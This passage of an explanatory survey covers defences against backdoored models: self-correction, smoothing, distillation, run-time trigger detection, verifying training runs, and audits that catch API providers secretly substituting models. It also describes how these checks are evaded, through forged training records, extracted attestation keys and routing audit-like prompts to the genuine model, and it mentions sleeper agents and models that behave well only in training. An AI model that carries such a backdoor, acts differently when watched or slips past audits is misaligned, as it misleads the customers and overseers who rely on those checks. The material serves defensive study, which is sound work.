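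Each of the two points, taken alone, has to be a uniformly random input, or the trainer could predict where the queries will be. Spacing the points evenly along the line doesn't achieve this, because nearly all random points in a high-dimensional ball are close to the surface. With 100 dimensions, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003%, lies within 90% of the radius. The 2024 paper derives a way of choosing the points that accounts for this.

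The two points are usually far from x and close to each other, which magnifies errors. If the second answer in the example were 54.1 instead of 54, the result would be 35.2, so an error of 0.1 would grow to 0.8. With n inputs, errors grow by a factor of roughly n. With 100 inputs, the theorem guarantees a credit score to within 10 points only if the suspect model is within 0.005 points of the right score on nearly all applications.

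The guarantee then covers every application, including one the attacker has chosen, with a negligible chance of failure. The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the 10-point margin. A second version of the method prevents systematic bias by comparing some of the model's answers with labelled examples, provided any errors in the labels aren't malicious. It reduces the growth of errors only slightly, from a factor of about n to about n^0.9, or from 100 to 63 in this example.

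### The cost compared with training afresh

Goldwasser and colleagues call a defence secure if its output is nearly the same whichever accurate model it starts from, so Snoogle gains nothing by delivering one accurate model instead of another. The bank can check the model's average accuracy on labelled examples, but it must assume that the right answers follow a simple pattern and that the inputs have a known, even spread.

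| Pattern of the right answers | Assumed inputs | How the program corrects the model | Saving over training afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | Uniform over a convex region | Two points on a line | Needs no labelled examples instead of at least about n |
| Nearly a polynomial of degree d | Uniform over a convex region | d + 1 points on a line | Needs no labelled examples instead of roughly n^d |
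| Nearly "Fourier-heavy", such as a shallow decision tree | Yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely | Rebuilds the whole function | Less computation |

For linear functions, removing a backdoor saves little compared with training a new model. If there are 100 inputs, a bank could fit its own linear model to a few hundred past applications.

The saving is larger for polynomials. A polynomial of degree d = 3 in n = 100 inputs has up to 176,851 coefficients, and learning them would take about that many labelled examples. But errors now grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, about 700 million here, so the suspect model would have to be almost perfect.

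The third method writes a function as a weighted sum of parities. A parity is +1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of certain features are "no". A function is Fourier-heavy if every parity it uses has a substantial weight. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds these parities by querying the suspect model, and the trainer can't hide a parity without making the model noticeably less accurate. The customer then works out the weights from labelled examples, so the finished model doesn't depend on the trainer's choices.

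This takes polynomial time for trees of depth log₂ n, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone. The accuracy requirement is again strict. For a tree of depth 6 with 64 features, the theorem covers only suspect models that are wrong on at most about seven inputs in a million. Confirming that a model is this accurate would take more than 400,000 labelled examples, even if it got every one right.

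No method of removing a backdoor without finding it can beat training afresh on every kind of data. A 2009 theorem by Feldman shows that if the inputs can have any distribution, choosing the queries gives a learner no general advantage over random labelled examples. The suspect model is useful mainly because the customer can choose its inputs, so a defence has to rely on some special property of the data.

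### Averaging over noisy inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analysed smoothing, a defence for models that return a score within a fixed range. The customer adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's scores. If two inputs differ by little compared with the noise, their noisy versions are almost the same, so their average scores must be close, even if the trainer built the model maliciously.

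Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each number in the input follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The most that a trigger can change the average then depends on its length:

| Length of the trigger | Largest possible change in the average score |
|---|---|
| σ/10 | 0.04 |
| σ | 0.38 |
| 3σ | 0.87 |

The theorem also shows that the averaged model stays accurate if the right score changes smoothly with the input. The bank can check this on past applications. But adding more noise to protect against larger triggers makes the model less accurate, and a trainer who knows σ can design a trigger too large for that noise to protect against.

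The guarantee can require a lot of noise. The signature hidden in a scanned payslip changes about 256 pixels by one unit of brightness each, so its length is √256 = 16. Ensuring that no trigger of that length changes the model's output by more than 0.04 would take noise with σ = 160. Brightness runs only from 0 to 255, so that much noise would make the payslip unreadable.

A trainer can also corrupt a whole region of inputs instead of using a small trigger. The 2024 paper gives the example of a tax authority whose fraud detector has a secret list of favoured people. If the detector clears every return that resembles one of theirs, all the noisy versions of a favoured person's return get the same wrong answer, while average accuracy hardly changes. Self-correction avoids this because it spreads its queries over all possible inputs.

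### Training a new model on the suspect model's answers

The bank can also use the suspect model only to label data, then train a new model on the labels. This provably removes the signature backdoor because an efficient algorithm, even one that chooses each query based on earlier answers, has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which the honest and backdoored models differ.

If the bank trains with the same random numbers, it therefore gets exactly the same new model from the backdoored model as it would from the honest one, except with negligible probability. The argument also covers the obfuscated backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues, because finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature or guessing a secret seed.

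The proof doesn't extend to the backdoor in random features. There, undetectability means only that honest and backdoored models look alike as a group. Any two of them may disagree about ordinary applications, so a backdoored model's answers could carry some of the hidden pattern. A copy that matched the suspect model on every possible input would also change its answer whenever someone added the key, but a copy trained on ordinary applications probably wouldn't, because adding the key produces inputs unlike its training data.

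There is no proof for the image classifiers of 2026 either. Eggen and colleagues' triggers exploit features that a new network would probably learn too, and some of these triggers often worked even on clean models. Training a new model could remove what the attacker added but still leave that weakness.

This works only if the bank chooses the queries. If Snoogle supplies the unlabelled applications, it can include some with triggers. A few signed applications would probably do little harm, since the new model might memorise them but is unlikely to learn how to verify signatures. But Snoogle could build in a second, simpler trigger and include many examples of it. The new model would then learn that trigger just as the BadNets classifiers did. The bank's recent applications carry some of the same risk, because Snoogle's clients may have submitted them, so applications from before the bank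 hired Snoogle are safer.

Language models add another difficulty, because ordinary prompts can contain the trigger. If a sleeper agent misbehaves whenever a prompt states a certain year, and the customer's prompts state that year, the new model will learn the bad behaviour along with everything else.

The October 2026 benchmark of defences against copying gives some indirect evidence that a backdoor may not pass to a student model, because many of the marks in a model's answers did not carry over to the student. A backdoor that never affects the answers should be even harder to pass on. But most of those marks were faint statistical patterns, and a student can more easily learn a consistent response to a common phrase.

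Training a new model suits a customer who has a downloaded model and plenty of data but few labels. The bank already has labelled applications, so it could train on those without using the suspect model.

### Recognising a triggered input when it arrives

A customer who keeps the suspect model could try to stop triggered inputs instead. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender:

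1. The attacker chooses an honest model f from some class of models, along with the distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a random input x*, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. The two cases are equally likely, and the defender can read the whole model.

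The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise the game could be hopeless for the defender. For example, each model might output 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x* could make it the honest model's special input and give the backdoored model a different one. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a model whose special input was somewhere else.

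With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers with 64 features, the VC dimension is 65. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

To test a suspicious input, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the delivered model, trains a new model on them, and checks its prediction for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the delivered model's. If the delivered model gives corrupted answers on one in a million inputs, about 82% of samples of 200,000 inputs contain no corrupted answer. For the linear classifier, Christiano and colleagues' proof then limits the defender's error rate to about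 0.1%, given a few thousand new models.

The general version of this defence takes exponential time. It becomes efficient for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. But some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees with uniformly random yes-or-no inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰. A leaf at depth 30 receives one input in 2³⁰, so a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching depth 30 or more. An input that triggers the backdoor reaches a leaf at depth a in the honest tree and depth b in the backdoored one. At least one input in 2^(a+b) reaches both leaves, and the trees disagree on all such inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. Almost certainly, a is below 30, in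 which case b is above 30. The defender can run the tree on just the input it receives and reject that input if it reaches depth 30 or more.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every logical circuit of polynomial size. In the proof, the honest model is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random. To make the backdoored model, the attacker removes from the function's key whatever would reveal the answer at the trigger input x*, stores the opposite answer there, and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender can't tell that the answer at x* is wrong. Neural networks can represent any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for all networks either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but a dishonest trainer could build it deliberately if obfuscation became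 practical.

### Correct answers without an alarm

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared two ways of handling a malicious input. A detector must raise an alarm whenever the model would answer wrongly, while a mitigator may either raise an alarm or supply a correct answer. They assumed an honest trainer, so their results concern attacks made through a model's inputs and don't cover planted backdoors.

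For classification, a detector can be converted into a mitigator, and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the model's answer along with any alarm, and a mitigator becomes a detector by comparing its own answer with the model's. Only one label is right, so if the mitigator is reliable, a disagreement means the model is probably wrong. In the self-correction example, the corrected answer of 60 differs from the model's answer of 7, but this comparison is possible only after someone asks about 20.

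The comparison fails when a question has many good answers, as with a model that writes text. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed such a task, where mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its problems have numbered levels, and a valid answer to a problem at level k is another problem about √k levels higher. Answering problems up to level k takes roughly k training examples.

The attacker starts with an easy problem and feeds the model its own answers until this produces a problem the model can't solve. The attacker then encrypts that problem. Half of all ordinary problems are encrypted too, so no efficient detector can recognise it as unusual. But the attacker can't reach problems much harder than those the model can solve. A defender who trained on a million examples can solve the attacker's problem after collecting on the order of a thousand new examples.

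The proof requires encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, digital signatures, and short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true. This task wouldn't arise in practice, but it rules out a general theorem that a defender must be able to recognise an attack to withstand it. Gluch and Goldwasser note that even for classification, it isn't clear whether the two defences are equivalent when the trainer is dishonest.

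### Large networks in 2026

Choudhary and colleagues argue that their attack on image classifiers shows the need for defences that neutralise backdoors without first detecting them, and they cite the 2024 paper as theoretical work in this direction. That paper's guarantees don't cover image classifiers, because the correct label for a photograph isn't close to a low-degree polynomial in its pixels, and photographs look nothing like uniformly random pixels. Querying the classifier with random pixels would show only how it labels noise. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that these techniques could work on real models in the future.

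Run-time defences face a similar gap. The VC dimension of a large network is usually at least proportional to its number of weights, and the voting defence would have to train many new networks to check a single input. Christiano and colleagues hope for faster defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the check on leaf depth does, but they have few examples. They are also interested in AI systems that might learn to behave well only during training. They consider learning-based defences unsatisfying for this problem, because a similar learning process would have caused it.

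Training a new model on the old one's answers is the easiest of these methods to apply to language models, and companies already distil them on a large scale. Fine-tuning the suspect model is cheaper, but it left some of the 2026 backdoors almost untouched. But the new model needs starting weights that the customer trusts. Most customers can't afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they would start from one they had downloaded, which could have a backdoor of its own.

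## Checking the training run and the model being served

A bank can ask its provider to prove how it trained a model, instead of inspecting or repairing the finished model. Suppose the bank and Snoogle agree on a training program, the data and the random numbers. These determine the weights, apart from rounding, so if Snoogle later adds a signature check or edits the last layers, the weights won't match those the agreed training produces. The bank can detect the mismatch without knowing anything about backdoors. If Snoogle also hosts the model, the bank needs to check that the answers come from the weights it checked.

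### Re-running a sample of the steps

The check that takes the least computation is to repeat part of the training. In proof of learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals as checkpoints and logs the examples used between them. The customer picks some of these checkpoints, reruns the training from each one to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the trainer's. The trainer does little extra computing but has to store a lot of data. Each checkpoint of ResNet-50, which has about 23 million weights, takes about 90 megabytes, so 200 checkpoints take 18 gigabytes.

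Random sampling is likely to miss a small change. If Snoogle departs from the program in one interval out of 1,000 and the bank re-runs 50 at random, the bank has a 5% chance of re-running the altered interval. Jia and colleagues had the customer re-run the steps that changed the weights most, but a dishonest trainer could spread a large change over many steps.

The customer also has to accept results that don't quite match, because chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 if you add from the left, because each 0.004 is rounded away, but 1.01 if you add the two small numbers first. Different chips add in different orders, so the weights they compute drift apart over many training steps.

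In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues exploited this allowance to forge a training record. They took a finished model, invented checkpoints leading up to it, and altered the training examples slightly until each re-run step landed close enough to the next checkpoint. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included the checking method's inventors, described forgeries that took less computation. They concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version of the method without a better understanding of how deep networks train. These forgeries were meant for claiming someone else's model, but a provider could use the same trick to make a backdoored model's training history look legitimate.

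### Paying a second firm to repeat the run

In the method of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), an auditor repeats the whole training run and has to get exactly the trainer's weights, with no allowance for small differences. Both compute in higher precision than they need and then round, which removes nearly all the differences in results between chips. Values almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers can still round differently, so the trainer logs which way it rounded them and the auditor rounds them the same way.

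If the final weights differ, the two firms look for the first step on which they disagree. Each has stored a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if any weight does. They compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half that contains the first disagreement, and so on. Finding the step in a million-step run takes about 20 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only that step to see which firm is wrong.

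The method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for ResNet-50 and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. Its main drawback is that the training must be run twice. As Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT*, this requires a third party who can re-run the training, and few could do this for the largest language models. This third party, the auditor, also sees the data. But a bank that can afford two firms needs only one of them to be honest.

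### Trusted hardware

Another way to check the run is to use a chip with a secret signing key built in by the manufacturer. The chip keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs. It also signs a statement identifying the program, a step called attestation. The statement can include hashes of the data, the random numbers and the finished weights.

Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that this protection slowed Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 7% on typical language-model queries. They measured serving, so the slowdown may be larger for training across thousands of chips.

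The bank has to trust the manufacturer and trust that Snoogle, which owns the machines, hasn't opened them up. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 to read attestation keys out of Intel-based machines. The attackers could then fake the protection on Nvidia's AI chips as well.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model was trained as agreed, without a trusted chip and without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer publishes commitments to both, which prevent it from changing them later, and then proves that running the agreed program on the committed data gives the committed weights.

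This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose Snoogle multiplies a matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The bank picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. It multiplies B by them to get (17, 23), then multiplies A by that to get (63, 143). The claimed product times the same numbers gives (63, 145), so the claim is false (the last entry should be 50). For matrices of 1,000 × 1,000, this check takes three million multiplications instead of a billion. If the random numbers come from a large range, a false product almost never passes.

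Proofs of training apply related checks to the matrix products in every training step, without revealing the numbers to the verifier. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so the trainer has to round every value to a fixed number of digits. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) studies proofs that allow for approximate arithmetic, which might eventually remove this restriction.

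The trainer's extra work is the main obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction, because it runs for a long time and each step builds on the last. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the VeriML system took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second calculation on a small image network. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, so the customer saved almost no time compared with rerunning the calculation.

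Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published in 2024, gives the customer one short proof of the whole training run, and checking it takes the same time however many steps there were. But the trainer needs about 15 minutes to prove each step for a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image network. One pass through 50,000 pictures in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps, or more than a month of proving. Another system, zkDL, proves a step in under a second for a network of the same size. It uses a graphics processor and a different kind of network, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

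Fine-tuning is easier to prove, because the trainer can leave the original weights unchanged and train small extra matrices. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step, or 31.2 seconds when the extra matrices are twice the size. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving a 10,000-step job would take about 47 hours, which a bank might well pay for.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques, so they settle for proving the finished model's score on a held-out test. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so it can't tailor the model to them. It then proves what score the committed model gets. Nobody can fake this score, but the test would still miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. Their timings cover the main operations rather than a complete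 system.

| Method | Extra work | What the customer checks | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Saving checkpoints | Some re-run steps | About 23 million parameters |
| Second firm | A full second run | Whether the weights match | 117 million |
| Trusted hardware | Under 7%, measured in serving | A signed statement | Whatever fits on the chips |
| Kaizen | About 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB, in 130 milliseconds | 10 million |
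| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | 4.1 MB, in 181 milliseconds | Extra matrices only |
| Liang and colleagues | 131 seconds per audit | A proof of the score, in under half a second | 13 billion |

### Flipping a coin for the random numbers

The backdoor in random features would pass any of these checks if they took the random numbers as given, because Snoogle tampers with nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. Blum showed in 1981 how two parties who don't trust each other can flip a coin at a distance, and the bank and Snoogle can use the same idea:

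1. Snoogle picks a random string a, adds some random padding, and sends the bank a hash of the two. The hash doesn't reveal a, and Snoogle can't find a different string that fits it.
2. The bank picks a random string b and sends it to Snoogle.
3. Snoogle reveals a and the padding, and the bank checks them against the hash.
4. Both compute the seed, which has a 1 wherever a and b differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

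If a is 10110010 and b is 01101100, the seed is 11011110. The seed is random as long as either party chose its string at random. Without the hash in step 1, whichever party sent its string last could choose the seed. A real seed might have 256 bits, and a public generator would stretch it into all the random numbers the training program needs.

Snoogle can still refuse to carry out step 3 if it dislikes the result, and ask to start again. Restarting could bias a single coin flip, but it would hardly help Snoogle plant a key. In a model with 1,200 honest cosine features, a key chosen in advance has about a 1 in 10⁸³⁹ chance of having an inner product within 0.1 of a half with every feature. The parties should also agree on the program and the data before flipping, or Snoogle could choose them to suit the seed.

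For random features, the bank can then rule out a planted key without an elaborate proof, by generating the hidden layer from the seed and comparing it with the one Snoogle delivered. The same comparison would catch the key that Bogdanov and colleagues hide in a fixed first layer. Ordinary training changes the starting weights, so for most networks the seed is useful only when combined with a check of the whole training run.

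### Data and expertise

A proof of training shows that the weights came from particular data and a particular program, but either could be designed to plant a backdoor. If Snoogle supplies some of the data, it can include images of stop signs with stickers on them, as in BadNets, and still give a valid proof that it trained on them. A zero-knowledge proof would even hide the stickers from the bank. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system that lets an auditor ask questions about the committed data later, but the auditor has to know what to ask.

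Many customers also pay for expertise. If Snoogle designs the network and writes the training program, it can make the program put a backdoor in the model, then prove that it followed the program exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a more serious problem than the overhead of the proofs, and leave it open. A proof of fine-tuning has a similar gap, because someone else may have trained the starting weights without proving how.

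### Claude's answers under other names

A customer of a hosted model can't assume that the advertised model is the one answering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly used Claude to answer its own customers, relaying almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, mostly to Claude Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages only about 55 requests per account, so none of them needed to look like a heavy user.

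DeepSeek did the same with selected requests. According to Anthropic, it searched incoming requests for text showing that they came from coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and sent some of those users' requests to Opus. Anthropic doesn't say how many.

The customers' data went to a company they hadn't chosen. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a state-owned company sent internal code and working credentials from several Chinese firms. DeepSeek passed on the full specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme and live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about this, and thinks DeepSeek probably didn't.

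Neither company has confirmed these details. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek didn't reply to a query sent outside office hours. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) says the regulator had questioned staff at both but had not decided on any penalty by 22 September.

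A provider that substitutes models usually answers with a cheaper one to save money. Moonshot's customers may instead have got better answers than they paid for. But anyone comparing Kimi, Moonshot's model, with its competitors might have been measuring Claude.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

A few hundred answers may reveal that a provider has substituted a different model, though one answer rarely does. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test relays, which resell access to other companies' models. They send 250 queries in total, repeating five simple questions, such as a request to pick a number from a list. Models pick some numbers more often than others. For example, if the genuine model picks 7 in 30 of 50 answers and the relay's model picks it in 12 of 50, the gap is about 3.6 standard deviations.

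The test combines the evidence from all five questions and raises an alarm at a 5% significance level, so it should falsely flag an honest relay about one time in 20. Miao and colleagues tried it on 240 pairs of models, with one model completely replacing the other, and report high detection rates. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The test needs only a trusted source of genuine answers, so it works for closed models too.

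Partial substitution is much harder to detect this way. If the relay in the example replaced only a tenth of its answers, the share of 7s would fall from 60% to about 56%, a difference too small to detect with 50 answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that judges each answer separately. The auditor, who needs the advertised model's weights, runs each answer through that model and adds up the surprisal, −ln p, of its tokens. Suppose the model always chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its own 100-token answers total 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 7. Answers of the same length from a substitute that uses those tokens 50%, 30% and 20% of the time average 112, more than four standard deviations higher.

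An honest provider could get similar totals by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. But a higher temperature affects every answer, while partial substitution affects only some. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by generating answers under 16 to 19 different honest settings.

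With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. The table shows how often the test detected a substitute when the auditor sent requests as an ordinary user would:

| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
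| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from the developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A cheaper Gemma model | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows that a closely related model can escape detection almost entirely, depending on how its provider runs it. Still, the method did much better than two earlier tests that the researchers adapted for comparison, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Neither earlier test detected the main substitutes at 10% in the settings used for the comparison.

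### How a provider can pass the tests

Miao and colleagues note that a relay can read each prompt and send anything that looks like an audit to the genuine model. Fifty requests for a random number, for example, are easy to recognise. DeepSeek's alleged method would have defeated many audits without needing to detect them, because requests that didn't come from the right coding tools would have gone to DeepSeek's own model.

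A customer can make an audit harder for the provider to detect by testing answers to its own real queries. If the advertised model's weights are public, a bank could in principle use them to score answers it has already received. The provider couldn't have recognised those queries as an audit, because the bank sent them for ordinary use.

An alarm doesn't prove fraud either. A hidden system prompt or a search tool can change the answers even when the host is running the advertised model, and Miao and colleagues found that for some models, even minor changes to the settings triggered their test. None of these tests would catch a host that overrides only the answers to signed inputs.

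### Tying each answer to one set of weights

Attested hardware could rule out such an override. The chip's signed statement identifies both the weights and the program that serves them, and the customer encrypts each request so that only that program can decrypt it. The provider then couldn't secretly forward requests to Claude. The bank would have to examine the program as well as the weights, since the program could contain the override. A provider that extracted a signing key could still fake the statement.

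Proofs of inference don't depend on a chip, but they are slow. zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof is less than 200 kilobytes. The later zkGPT takes under 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, which is roughly a hundred times smaller.

A customer can demand proofs for a random sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose Snoogle uses a different model for 10% of requests. If the bank picks 50 answers at random after receiving them and demands proofs for those, it has a 99.5% chance of picking at least one that Snoogle can't prove. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take Snoogle 12.5 hours. For a language model, the proofs would also have to cover the random numbers used to choose tokens, because a provider that controlled those numbers could steer the answers.

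If the weights are secret, the bank sees only a commitment to them. The proofs then show that the same model produced all the answers, but the bank still needs someone it trusts to confirm which model that is. If the committed weights contain a backdoor, the answers it triggers will still come with valid proofs.
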